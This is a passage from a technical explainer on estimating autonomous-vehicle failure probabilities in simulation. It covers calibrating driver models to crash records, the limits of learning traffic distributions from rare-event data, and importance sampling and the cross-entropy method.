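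Even in an accurate table, small errors can build up over a long simulation. Suppose that at each step a car at a comfortable distance has a 1% chance of moving up close behind the one ahead, and a close follower has a 9% chance of dropping back. In the long run the car is close 1 / (1 + 9) of the time, or 10%. If the table has 1.2% and 8% instead, the long-run share becomes 1.2 / (1.2 + 8), or 13%. That is almost a third more tailgating, from errors that would be hard to notice in any single step.

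Yan and colleagues correct for this by treating the traffic as a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states with fixed probabilities. Over time, the chain settles into a stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time spent in each state (the 10% and 13% above). An optimisation program adjusts the table until this distribution matches the shares in the recordings. The corrected table then matches how people drive over the long run as well as from one moment to the next, at least for the states that the data cover.

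### Adding the crashes

At 20 to 40 metres per second, 8,200 hours of driving covers between about 370,000 and 730,000 miles. At 3 crashes per million miles, that distance would include one or two crashes. That is too few to estimate how people crash from a table of counts, and the crash rate of a simulator built only on such data will depend on noise and smoothing. The Michigan group therefore adds the crashes separately.

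In Part I, Liu and colleagues start from a US national survey in which drivers' failures to notice something accounted for 41% of crashes, bad decisions for 33%, poor execution for 11% and sleep-related causes for 7%. They represent error in the simulator as a lapse of attention. At every step, each vehicle has a probability p of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a time t. Its driving is otherwise unchanged. A driver who ignores the car in the next lane may cut in on it, and one who ignores an oncoming car may turn left across its path.

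The lapse has a duration, because inattention that lasts only a tenth of a second would be unrealistic. The formula for P(x) stays correct only if the state includes who is ignoring whom and for how much longer. The scheme may be too simple, because it uses the same lapse to represent both failing to notice a car and misjudging a gap. In both cases a car pulls out in front of another, but a driver who misjudged the gap is watching the other car and may brake a moment later.

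The base probabilities of these errors are guesses, so Liu and colleagues calibrate them against crash records. For each type of crash k and type of error i, a matrix entry A(k,i) gives the amount that the error contributes to that crash. A factor I(i) scales the probability of each error up or down. If crashes rise in proportion to errors, the simulated frequency of crash type k is

R̂(k) = Σ A(k,i) × I(i), summed over the error types i

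The program searches for factors between 0.5 and 2 that minimize the total difference between R̂(k) and the recorded frequencies R(k).

As a made-up example, suppose a simulation includes two errors. Ignoring the car ahead causes 0.8 rear-end and 0.2 side-on crashes per million miles, and ignoring a crossing car causes 2.5 side-on crashes. The simulation then has 0.8 rear-end and 2.7 side-on crashes per million miles, while the records show 1.2 and 1.8. Multiplying the first error's crash rates by 1.5 gives the recorded 1.2 rear-end crashes and 0.3 of the side-on ones. The other 1.5 side-on crashes must come from the second error, so its factor is 0.6. Both crash types then match the records.

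In practice, crashes are not quite proportional to errors, because one driver's lapse often becomes a crash only if another driver is careless too. Liu and colleagues therefore run the simulation again with the new probabilities, recalculate them, and repeat until the mix of crashes stabilizes.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator of the same name that adds danger more explicitly, by giving each hazard a condition, a behaviour and a probability. For example, when a vehicle is within 20 metres of one ahead that is going at least 5 metres per second slower, it may, with the given probability, behave in a way that leads to a rear-end crash. Other hazards include a pedestrian who runs across the road, a cyclist who swerves and a driver who fails to give way. This method is easier to inspect than a general lapse of attention, but it includes only the hazards that someone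 thought of, whereas a lapse can lead to crashes that nobody specified.

Parts of the environment are hard to check from the publications. Part I reuses the behaviour model from the earlier highway work, but Mcity has six junctions with traffic lights, three roundabouts and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour (about 13 metres per second), well below the speeds in the highway data. The group names its recordings for a companion set of fixed scenarios, which includes 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public dataset of urban driving. It does not name the recordings on which it based the drivers in the full Mcity traffic.

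### Models that learn all the road users together

A table of counts works only when the state is small. At a roundabout, a driver may be watching four or five others, and the table needs too many cells to be practical. Neural networks work better here because they can generalise from similar situations.

NeuralNDE, which Yan, Zou and colleagues at Michigan described in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), learns the behaviour of all the vehicles at a site together. Like GAIL, it uses a discriminator to make the simulated traffic resemble the recorded traffic. A separate mechanism for crashes checks at each step whether the vehicles' predicted movements would make them collide. If so, a second network usually replaces the movements with safe ones, but occasionally, with a probability that the designers set, the program lets the conflict go ahead.

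This method also combines ordinary driving data with crash data. The designers use the recordings to model how people drive, and crash statistics to set how often the safety mechanism does not intervene. The method has the same weakness as the calibrated lapses. Because the designers can set the crash rate, they cannot also use it to test the model.

More recent models resemble the language models behind chatbots. SMART, published in 2024, cuts each vehicle's path into short standard pieces of movement, encodes the road map in a similar way, and predicts the next piece from the preceding ones. These models can use the last second or so of everyone's movement, so they relax the Markov assumption. The probability of a run is still a product of one factor per step, with each factor also conditioned on the recent past.

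Researchers compare such models on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition based on recordings from Waymo's cars. Entrants receive about one second of a recorded scene and generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The organisers use these versions to calculate how probable the real outcome was for each of several features, such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest road user, collisions and leaving the road. They combine the results into a realism score between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues report that SMART had the best performance at the time. The leading entries in 2025 scored a little under 0.8.

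These scores are useful for choosing between models of everyday behaviour but are of very little use for estimating crash rates. At 30 miles per hour a car covers about 0.07 miles in eight seconds, so a human driver with 3 crashes per million miles would crash in 1 of every 5 million such stretches. With 32 simulated futures per scene, the smallest nonzero collision share for a scene is 3%. A model whose cars crash once in 100,000 scenes would score much the same as one whose cars crash once in 5 million, although a failure probability computed with the first could be 50 times that computed with the second.

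Sun and colleagues also object that most of these models work only for short periods, such as eight seconds, or for particular places. Such models may be enough to test an isolated cut-in, but a test that drives a car around a whole town needs traffic that stays realistic for many minutes. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) still regard this as a significant challenge.

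### Checking the distribution against traffic

Developers first check the model on recordings they kept out of training. If it assigns high probability to what those drivers did next, it has learned patterns that hold beyond its training recordings. But rare behaviour barely affects the result of this check either. Suppose a dangerous swerve happens at one step in a million, and one model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 when it happens while another gives it 1 in a million. Their average log-probabilities per step would differ by 0.000007, too small to notice among the differences in how the models handle ordinary driving.

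A more demanding test is to run the simulation for a long time and compare its speeds and gaps with recorded ones, because this reveals errors that build up. The comparison should cover speeds and gaps jointly. A simulator that draws them independently, as in the I-80 starting conditions, can match the recorded speeds and the recorded gaps perfectly and still put fast cars too close together. Comparing extremes also helps, such as the share of time that drivers spend less than half a second behind the car in front, because the average gap can be right when that share is badly wrong.

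The Michigan environment has not passed this check. Liu and colleagues show how traffic density, speed and waiting times at lights vary in their simulated Mcity, and conclude that the simulation produces diverse traffic. They acknowledge that they have no real data to compare with these results. Mcity is a test site, so it has no everyday traffic.

The simulation has 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and of the road types where crashes happen also closely resembles Ann Arbor's. Liu and colleagues say the agreement in crash rates confirms the simulation's fidelity.

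The agreement on crash types is almost certainly a fit and not an independent test, because the calibration in Part I exists to make the simulated crash types match the recorded ones. The formula suggests that the calibration also fits the overall crash rate. Doubling every error factor doubles every R̂(k) but leaves the proportions between crash types unchanged, so the calculation makes most sense if R(k) is a number of crashes per mile, and those numbers add up to the total rate. Sun and colleagues write more explicitly about the same simulator that the probabilities of hazards can be calibrated so that both the overall accident rate and its distribution match real crash data.

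Part I doesn't name the records used as the target, so they may differ from the ones in the comparison. Even if they do, two sets of crash statistics for the same region would probably be similar, so matching the second after fitting the first would be weak evidence.

The figure of 3.00 is less certain than the close match makes it seem. In March 2025, Sun and colleagues gave the rate for an average human driver as 1.86 crashes per million miles, without citing a source. By May, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the two-part study, used 3.00. The simulation would have 58% too many crashes if measured against the older figure. The rate of 3.00 also covers all of Michigan, including motorways, winter roads and night driving, while the simulated traffic is on town streets in good weather, so there is no particular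 reason to expect the two crash rates to match.

Calibrating a simulator to crash records is sensible, since one whose human drivers crash a hundred times too often would be of little use. But after calibration, a matching crash rate is no longer evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically, because many combinations of errors produce the same rate. For example, frequent short lapses and occasional long ones could both give 3 crashes per million miles among human drivers, yet a tested car that keeps a larger gap would avoid most of the crashes caused by short lapses and fewer of those caused by long ones.

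A real test needs data that was not used in the fitting. The Michigan group could calibrate on the crashes of 2016 to 2018 and try to predict those of 2019 to 2021, although the pandemic changed traffic in the later period. A harder and more informative test would be to calibrate the lapses at one set of junctions and then, without adjusting them, simulate junctions with a different layout and a known crash history. The group could also fit the simulator to the crash types and then check it against other data, such as impact speeds or the number of near misses that roadside cameras record. Near misses are especially useful because they are common enough to count at a single junction within weeks, and counting them will often expose a simulator that produces the right number of crashes for the wrong reasons.

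## When the base distribution can be estimated and when it cannot

Even if a simulator's crash rate matches the real one after calibration, its estimate of the failure probability may still be wrong. The estimate's accuracy depends on how much information the recordings contain about the conditions in which the tested car fails. P₀ still denotes the distribution of real traffic, and Q denotes the distribution an analyst learns from data. If A is the set of conditions under which the driving policy fails, the simulator computes Q(A), but the analyst wants P₀(A), the real failure probability p.

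### How close Q has to be

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same conditions. Since failure is one such event,

|P₀(A) − Q(A)| ≤ total variation distance between P₀ and Q

This holds for any set A, so it covers every driving policy and every threshold. But it limits only the absolute error, and p is tiny. If Q(A) is 1 in a million and the distance is 1 in 10,000, p could be anything from 0 to 101 in a million. Guaranteeing p to within 10% requires a distance below 1 in 10 million.

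No traffic dataset comes near that accuracy. If an analyst divides all road situations into 1,000 equally likely cells and estimates the probability of each by counting n independent recordings, the expected distance between the estimated and true distributions is about 0.4 × √(1,000 / n). That is 0.04 for 100,000 recordings, and reducing it to 1 in 10 million would take 16 million billion recordings. At 200 metres each, they would cover as much road as all the driving in the United States over about 600 years. A thousand cells is also a very coarse description of traffic. If the analyst models a run step by step, errors can add up, so a ten-second run with 100 steps needs an accuracy of about 1 in a billion at each step. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, warn that when dangerous behaviour has a probability of around 1 in a million, "a small absolute error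 could be fatal".

The bound describes the worst case, though. A model whose share of grey cars is 5 percentage points too low is at least 0.05 away from real traffic, but this error hardly affects the estimate of p if the policy ignores colour. If real traffic produces every condition in A between half as often and twice as often as Q does, then p is within a factor of two of Q(A), however wrong Q is about everything else. Whether recordings can make Q that accurate depends on what the conditions in A consist of.

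### Behaviour that the recordings miss

Consider a behaviour that occurs in one of every 100,000 segments of driving, perhaps a driver reversing along a motorway to reach a missed exit. The probability that 100,000 independent segments include no example of it is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that an event that happens on average once in N trials is absent from a sample of N trials with a probability of at least e⁻², or 13.5%. They use this bound to show that a road test of that length may not distinguish an unsafe car from a perfect one. The bound also applies to the recordings from which analysts learn Q.

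A model trained on a sample without the reversing driver may never produce one. If it never does, and the policy crashes in one in ten such encounters, these encounters add 1 in a million to the real p but nothing to Q(A). A single sighting in the sample helps only a little, because one example in 100,000 segments is compatible, at 95% confidence, with true rates from 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000.

If a behaviour never appears in n segments, the analyst can still be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. For 100,000 segments the limit is 30 in a million, so the behaviour cannot add more than that to p even if the policy crashes every time. That limit is low enough for checking a requirement of 1 in 1,000 but too high for checking one of 1 in a million. It also applies only to behaviours that someone thought to look for.

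*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes the same difficulty for object-recognition software. Rare cases may be missing from the data, yet ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise when nothing has broken, requires developers to determine how much these cases add to the remaining risk. A rare case can be as small as an altered patch of an image, which nobody would think to list. But some rare cases are easy to handle, since a policy may treat the reversing car like any other obstacle and stop in time.

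An analyst can also exclude real behaviour by choosing a formula for convenience. In the I-80 model of O'Kelly and colleagues, no car starts a run faster than 20 metres per second. If 1% of real cars did, about 5% of real runs with five surrounding cars would include at least one such car. The model's distribution, Q, gives these runs zero probability, so sampling from Q will never reveal the failures among them.

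### The shape of the tail

Every dataset contains braking, but very little of it is extreme. Suppose that accelerations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres per second squared, and that the tested car is in danger only if the driver ahead brakes harder than 8. The analyst might fit a normal distribution or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and tails that fall off more slowly. With the same standard deviation, they give these frequencies:

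| Braking harder than (m/s²) | Normal, per million | Laplace, per million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22,800 | 29,600 | 1.3 |
| 4.5 | 1,350 | 7,180 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 32 | 1,750 | 55 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 265 | 5,500 |

The two curves nearly agree at 3 but differ by a factor of 5,500 at 8. If an analyst fits a formula to ordinary braking and uses it to estimate the probability of emergency braking, the estimate depends mostly on which formula they chose. With enough data, the analyst can count emergency braking events instead. Among 100,000 independent observations, about 27 would exceed 8 under the Laplace distribution, and almost certainly none would under the normal. But if the true frequency is 1 in a million, a sample of that size will probably contain no examples, and the analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution.

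There is good reason to doubt the normal distribution. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a neural network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's next acceleration from its recent movements. They divided each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation and studied the results for human-driven and automated cars in the United States, Europe and China. They found that a shifted power law fits well. It gives the share δ of errors larger than σ standard deviations as

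δ = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k)

where a sets the scale and k, a negative number, determines how heavy the tail is. Errors beyond five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as a normal distribution predicts. For the power law, the average ratio of observed to predicted frequency was 0.88.

The figure of 71,000 probably exaggerates the effect of tail shape. A normal distribution puts about 6 in 10 million observations beyond five standard deviations, and 71,000 times that is about 4%. Chebyshev's inequality limits any distribution to 4% beyond five of its true standard deviations. For MicroSimACC, one of the automated-driving datasets, the fitted law puts about 21% beyond five predicted standard deviations. The network must therefore have predicted standard deviations that were too small, at least for that dataset, and this accounts for some of the excess.

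The fitted tails also vary from place to place. Six of the fits come from different locations in highD, a collection of recordings from German motorways. According to the fitted curves for acceleration along the road, errors beyond five standard deviations make up 0.5% of the total at one location and 1.6% at another, a threefold difference. At twenty standard deviations, the same curves differ 50-fold. The curves also have no maximum, whereas tyre grip limits how hard a real car can brake, so an analyst has to choose where to cut them off.

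Still, Chen and colleagues report that a traffic simulator using the power law produced realistic crash rates without correction afterwards. If others can reproduce this, the crash records can serve as an independent test of the simulator.

### Two ordinary things at once

Many crashes happen only when two conditions coincide. Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard once per 1,000 km and the gap is dangerously short 1% of the time. If the two are independent, they coincide once per 100,000 km. But dense traffic causes both, and if half of all hard braking happens at short gaps, they coincide once per 2,000 km, which is 50 times as often.

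The analyst can check from recorded driving whether hard braking and short gaps are independent, and does not need to guess. Recordings covering 100,000 km contain about 100 cases of hard braking. If short gaps make up about 1% of driving, about one of these cases will occur at a short gap if the two are independent, compared with about 50 if half of all hard braking happens at short gaps. Fifty cases are also enough to estimate how often the two coincide, with a standard error of about 14%.

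Independence is harder to check when the separate events are already rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want every object to be detected by at least two independent sensing systems, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate sensing to a standard of one fatality per billion hours. If each system fails dangerously once in 30,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, which meets the standard. But fog can degrade a camera and a lidar together. If 10% of one system's failures coincided with the other's, double failures would be about 3,000 times as common. In 100,000 hours we would expect only about three failures of each system and quite possibly no double failure, so we could not rule out this overlap from the recordings.

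The frequencies of larger combinations are hard to estimate even when each factor is common. Fifty factors, each present in 1% of segments, form 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible triples. If the factors are independent, a sample of 100,000 segments contains about ten examples of each pair, but only one example for every ten triples. The analyst can check the pair frequencies against the sample but must assume that the triple frequencies follow from them.

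That assumption sometimes fails. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives an example with a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and someone is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any reasonable dataset includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may contain few examples of this arrangement.

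### Common and rare ingredients

These examples suggest that analysts can estimate the probability of a rare outcome if the conditions that lead to it are common and the recordings show how often they occur together. Suppose hard braking at a short gap occurs once per 2,000 km, and the policy crashes in one of every 500 such cases. It then crashes this way once per million kilometres. A recording of 100,000 km would probably contain no such crash, but analysts can still estimate the crash rate in simulation because the recording would contain about 50 cases of hard braking at a short gap.

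Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A million Powerball tickets would probably not include a jackpot winner, because the odds are about 1 in 292 million. The comparison is a sound warning about training data, but anyone can calculate those odds without seeing a winner. They follow from how the balls are drawn, and watching ordinary draws is enough to check that the balls come up equally often.

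If an outcome depends on something rare, such as a driver asleep at the wheel or a car on the wrong side of a motorway, the analyst needs an assumption or another kind of data. Roadside cameras record far more vehicles than a fleet of instrumented cars can, and crash records cover whole states, so the Michigan group calibrates its simulated errors to them. These sources may give the frequency of an event without showing how people behave during it. Experiments with volunteers in driving simulators can show some of that behaviour.

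One practical check is to take the failing runs, list the conditions each one required, and count how often each condition occurs in the recordings. A count of 100 gives a relative error of about 10% in the condition's estimated frequency, and a count of 10 gives about 30%. If most failures required conditions with high counts, and the recordings cover their combinations, P₀ can be estimated for that policy even though the total variation bound guarantees nothing. P₀ cannot be estimated if most failures come from the edge of a fitted formula, where there are no recordings. The check will not detect a condition missing from Q, since no simulated run can contain it.

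Whether a dataset is large enough to estimate the base distribution can also change as the car improves. A mediocre driving policy fails in common situations, which a modest dataset will cover. Once the developers have fixed those failures, the remaining ones depend on rarer conditions, and the same dataset may no longer be enough.

### Is the simulator as hard to validate as the car?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator validated for one driving policy can be wrong for another. In their example, testing shows that the simulated crash probability for the first policy is within one in a billion of the real one. The developers then switch to a new policy that, with a probability of 1 in 100 million, makes a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The simulated drivers may not react in this way, because nobody modelled the manoeuvre. If they don't,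 the simulator's error is ten times the tolerance of the test.

Agreement on one policy's crash probability is not enough to validate the simulator for other policies. An analyst can also validate how other drivers respond in each situation, and those findings apply to any policy that stays within the situations covered by the recordings. Because the simulator runs the real driving policy, any strange manoeuvre the policy makes will occur in simulation if there are enough runs, and the only unknown is how other drivers would respond. The analyst can stop every run in which the tested car enters a situation the recordings don't cover and count that run as a failure. Provided the model is right about the situations they do cover, the real p is no higher than the total probability of these failures and the simulated crashes.

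In the example, this precaution adds 1 in 100 million to the estimate, which is negligible if the requirement is 1 in a million. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want no more than one fatality per billion hours, and at that level their objection seems decisive. The precaution also depends on the simulator recording whatever confused the drivers. If the car's brake lights flicker and the simulator records only positions and speeds, the situation will look familiar.

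Validating a simulator need not take as much road testing as validating the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that their safety target would require 30 billion miles of road testing, which developers would have to repeat after changing a single line of the planning software. But data on how drivers respond to familiar situations remain useful for the next version of that software.

### Heavy tails

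Koopman's main objection is that there may be too many kinds of dangerous surprise for testing to reveal them all. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines a car that meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles and drives a billion test miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the developers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the developers see about 1% of them, and after they fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles. Koopman calls the distribution heavy-tailed when so much of the risk lies in events that are individually too rare to appear in testing.

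In the second version, an analyst who learned Q from the same billion miles would conclude that the repaired car was almost perfect, when on the road it would be nearly as dangerous as before. Q would contain only about 1,000 of the 100,000 kinds of surprise, each at roughly 100 times its true frequency, and the developers had fixed exactly those 1,000.

Holding back some of the data solves much of this problem. If the analyst builds Q from a separate billion miles that the developers have never seen, Q will contain about 1,000 surprises, and only about ten will be of kinds already fixed. The estimate will then be close to the true rate of one per 1.01 million miles, even though Q still omits nearly all the kinds of surprise. Heavy tails therefore make it very hard to fix a car by testing, but they do not always prevent an analyst from estimating p, although obtaining a billion miles of separate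 recordings remains an obstacle.

The test log can also show how heavy the tail is. Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed that the share of future events that will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of events so far. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, nearly all of them will have appeared more than once in a billion miles, so new kinds should be very rare. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises will be the only one of their kind, so about 99% of future surprises will be of a new kind. The estimate depends on how the engineers divide surprises into kinds.

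Some evidence suggests that unusual situations cause only a small share of today's crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* cites a study that found over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is encouraging for the method, since ordinary conditions are the ones recordings cover. But Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the car's training data, so a scene that looks ordinary in a crash report could still be an edge case. The share of crashes from unusual causes should also rise as developers fix the common failures.

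*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises the terminology of industry safety standards for emphasising specifically identified hazards. A traffic model built from a list of hazards has the same limitation. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends building cars that can detect surprises and remain safe when they occur.

Robotaxi companies now do something similar by having the car request help from a remote human assistant. Koopman points out that the assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene. A simulation that ends after ten seconds, as the OpenPilot runs did, cannot include this help. Testing the driving software alone will also not give the failure probability of the service passengers use.

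### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the essential problem is that dangerous events are rare and a great many variables affect them, including weather, road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby. As a result, most recordings contain very little information about danger, which Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. They do not see the shape of the tail as the essential problem.

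The rarity of dangerous events affects training as well as data collection. To train a neural network, a program repeatedly uses a batch of examples to estimate which change to the network's weights would improve its average performance, then makes that change. If only one example in a million is informative about dangerous behaviour, the others contribute nothing to the estimate on average but still add random noise. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the estimate is then at least a million times what it would be if the program ignored the uninformative examples.

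A driver model can therefore be wrong about behaviour that its training data contain. The recordings may include 50 cases of hard braking at short gaps among hundreds of millions of ordinary moments. Those 50 are enough to estimate the rate by counting, but a network trained on all the recordings learns almost nothing from them. Liu and Feng report that in perception, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing remedies usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. They suggest training only on the rare examples, but note that these are hard to define and identify. In the 2022 version, they add that the network would need near misses as well as crashes.

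A sensible precaution when estimating P₀ is to count the rare situations directly and compare their frequency with how often the trained model produces them. The model may produce them too often or too rarely, and such simulation errors can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

As Liu and Feng point out, the rarity of an event determines how much data an analyst needs to count it. But when there are too few examples to count, the analyst has to extrapolate, and the estimate then depends heavily on the shape of the distribution's tail, as in the braking example.

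### Drivers who react to the tested car

Other drivers respond to what the tested car does, so the traffic around a hesitant car differs from the traffic around an assertive one. Strictly speaking, no single distribution of complete runs applies to every policy. The Michigan formula accounts for much of this because the state s in P(u | s) includes the tested car's position and speed. The same rule for how drivers respond can then be used for every policy, even though the mix of situations changes. If a policy leaves large gaps, for example, simulated drivers will cut into them as often as people cut into similar gaps in the recordings.

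Estimating the base distribution from recordings of human drivers assumes that people treat a driverless car as they would a human-driven car in the same position. But someone who has learned that robotaxis always give way may be more willing to cut in front of one. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their data, which came from human drivers, do not show how people interact with autonomous vehicles, and say this is why they built a simulator. But the simulator cannot supply the missing information, because its simulated drivers learned from the same recordings.

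Recordings made around driverless cars can show how people behave near them. By early 2026, Waymo had opened its robotaxis to the public in ten American cities, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Cut-ins are common, so recordings from a few thousand kilometres of driving would show whether people cut in front of these cars twice as often as in front of other cars. If they do, and each cut-in is equally dangerous, the crash rate from cut-ins doubles. An estimate based on ordinary traffic would then be substantially wrong, but it could be corrected. Recordings would reveal much less about how people respond to a manoeuvre that the car makes once in a million kilometres, because hardly any would include it.

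### Traffic that changes

Traffic also varies between cities and over time, and sometimes only the mix of familiar conditions changes. If a policy fails 20 times as often in rain as in dry weather, moving it from a city where it rains 5% of the time to one where it rains 15% of the time roughly doubles p. The analyst can calculate this without new traffic recordings by reweighting the failure rates for wet and dry roads, as long as people in both cities drive alike in the rain.

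Local customs are harder to allow for. Koopman's examples include the Pittsburgh Left, in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic just as the light goes green, and students who run from their buses across a busy road a few minutes before class. A model trained in another city may give these behaviours almost no probability, and reweighting its existing runs will not add them. But they are common where they occur, so a fairly small amount of local recording is enough to estimate how often they happen.

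Change over time undermines mileage records more than simulation. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update and every change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier driving experience. After an update, an analyst can run the new software in the same simulated traffic. When the traffic itself changes, for instance because electric scooters become popular, both the old mileage and the old Q may be out of date. An analyst can look for such changes by building Q from the earlier recordings and testing it on the later ones, although this will mainly reveal changes in common behaviour.

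### What the search is worth when P₀ is wrong

O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their search still finds dangerous scenarios even when P₀ is wrong. Norden and colleagues say the same but add that the estimate of p is then biased. They call their sampling method unbiased, but this means only that its average result equals Q(A), the value for the simulated traffic. They acknowledge that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic models of human behaviour.

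This reply justifies using the method to find faults, but drops the claim that p measures the risk on real roads. Even the search for faults depends partly on Q, because it can find only failures that the simulated traffic allows. In the I-80 model, no car starts at a standstill, so the search cannot show how the policy handles a car already stopped in its lane when the simulation begins.

Norden and colleagues' test of OpenPilot shows that some findings are useful even without an accurate base distribution. They found crashes in which direct sunlight blinded the camera. The perception software correctly reported that it was very uncertain where the car ahead was, but the planning software did not respond cautiously and accelerated into that car. This fault is worth fixing however often sunlight blinds the camera. They also found that the median likelihood of failures caused by rain was twice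 that of failures caused by direct sunlight, but this comparison holds only for the weather they had programmed.

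## Estimating the probability by importance sampling

After choosing the base distribution P₀, the analyst must estimate the failure probability p from a manageable number of simulated runs. Here P₀ is the traffic distribution the simulator uses, whether or not it matches real traffic.

The simplest method is naive Monte Carlo, which draws N runs from P₀ and takes the share that fail as the estimate. Its relative error, meaning the standard error divided by p, is

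relative error = √((1 − p) / (N × p)) ≈ 1 / √(N × p)

The precision of the estimate depends only on the number of failures observed, which is N × p on average. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If p is 1 in 100,000, getting that many takes about 10 million runs, or a little over three years of driving at ten seconds per run. The I-80 estimate at the strictest threshold is based on only about sixteen failures, so its relative error is 25%.

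### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. Write p₀(x) for the probability density of conditions x under P₀, q(x) for their density under the new distribution, and 1{f(x) ≤ γ} for a quantity that is 1 when the run fails and 0 when it doesn't. Then

p = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} p₀(x) dx = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} × [p₀(x) / q(x)] × q(x) dx

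The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from q, so the analyst can estimate it by drawing N runs from q and computing

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(Xᵢ) × 1{f(Xᵢ) ≤ γ}, with w(x) = p₀(x) / q(x)

The weight w is the likelihood ratio. If q makes a dangerous cut-in a thousand times as common as in ordinary traffic, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased as long as q gives some probability to every failure that can happen under P₀.

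The variance of p̂ is the average of w² × 1{f(x) ≤ γ} under q, minus p², all divided by N. Even if q produces many failures, a few with enormous weights can therefore make the estimate worse than the naive one.

There is a perfect choice of q, which O'Kelly and colleagues write as

q*(x) = 1{f(x) ≤ γ} × p₀(x) / p

Under q*, every run fails, the different kinds of failure appear in the same proportions as in ordinary traffic, and every weight equals p, so one run would give the exact answer. But the formula for q* contains p, the number we are looking for, and drawing from q* requires knowing in advance which conditions make the car fail. Practical methods therefore try to approximate q*.

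### A sampler that finds half the failures

Suppose that X is a single number with a standard normal distribution and that a run fails when X is above 4. The true probability is 3.2 in 100,000, so 10,000 naive runs will probably contain no failure at all. Now draw the 10,000 runs from a normal distribution centred on 4 instead. About half of them fail, and the weight of a run is

w(x) = e^(8 − 4x)

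which is 0.00034 at x = 4 and falls quickly beyond it. The relative error comes out at about 2%. Naive sampling would need some 70 million runs to do as well.

If the run fails when X is above 4 or below −4, the true probability doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. But the sampler is still centred on 4, eight standard deviations from −4, and the chance that even one of the 10,000 runs lands below −4 is less than 1 in 100 billion. The analyst will again see an estimate of 3.2 in 100,000, half the true value, with a reported error of 2%.

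This estimator is still unbiased. A run at −4 would have a weight of about 26 billion, and over endless repetitions the absurdly large estimates from such runs would bring the average up to the right value. The estimator's true standard error is more than 300,000 times p, but the analyst computes the standard error from the sample, which contains no sign of the other region.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a more general version, in which a run fails above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3. As γ grows, the true relative error of a sampler centred on γ grows exponentially. But the estimate stays close to the probability of the upper region alone, and the error computed from the sample grows far more slowly than the true error. The missed region can also be the more probable one. With γ at 4 and k at 0.75, failures below −3 are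 43 times as common as those above 4, yet the sampler's estimate would still be 3.2 in 100,000.

An analyst who knows about both regions can easily fix this by drawing half the runs from a normal distribution centred on 4 and half from one centred on −4. The error is again 2%, but the estimates now centre on the correct probability. Arief and colleagues call the most likely failure in each such region a dominating point, and a good sampler has to cover all of them.

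### The cross-entropy method

Nobody knows in advance which simulated traffic situations lead to failures, so the sampler has to be learned. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which learns the sampler in rounds.

1. Choose a family of distributions whose shape depends on some adjustable parameters, and start from one member of it, such as P₀ itself.
2. Draw a batch of runs from the current distribution and compute the safety measure for each.
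3. Set a temporary threshold so that a small share ρ of the batch falls at or below it, for instance the most dangerous 1%. If that threshold is already stricter than γ, use γ.
4. Keep only the runs at or below the temporary threshold, and weight each by its likelihood ratio.
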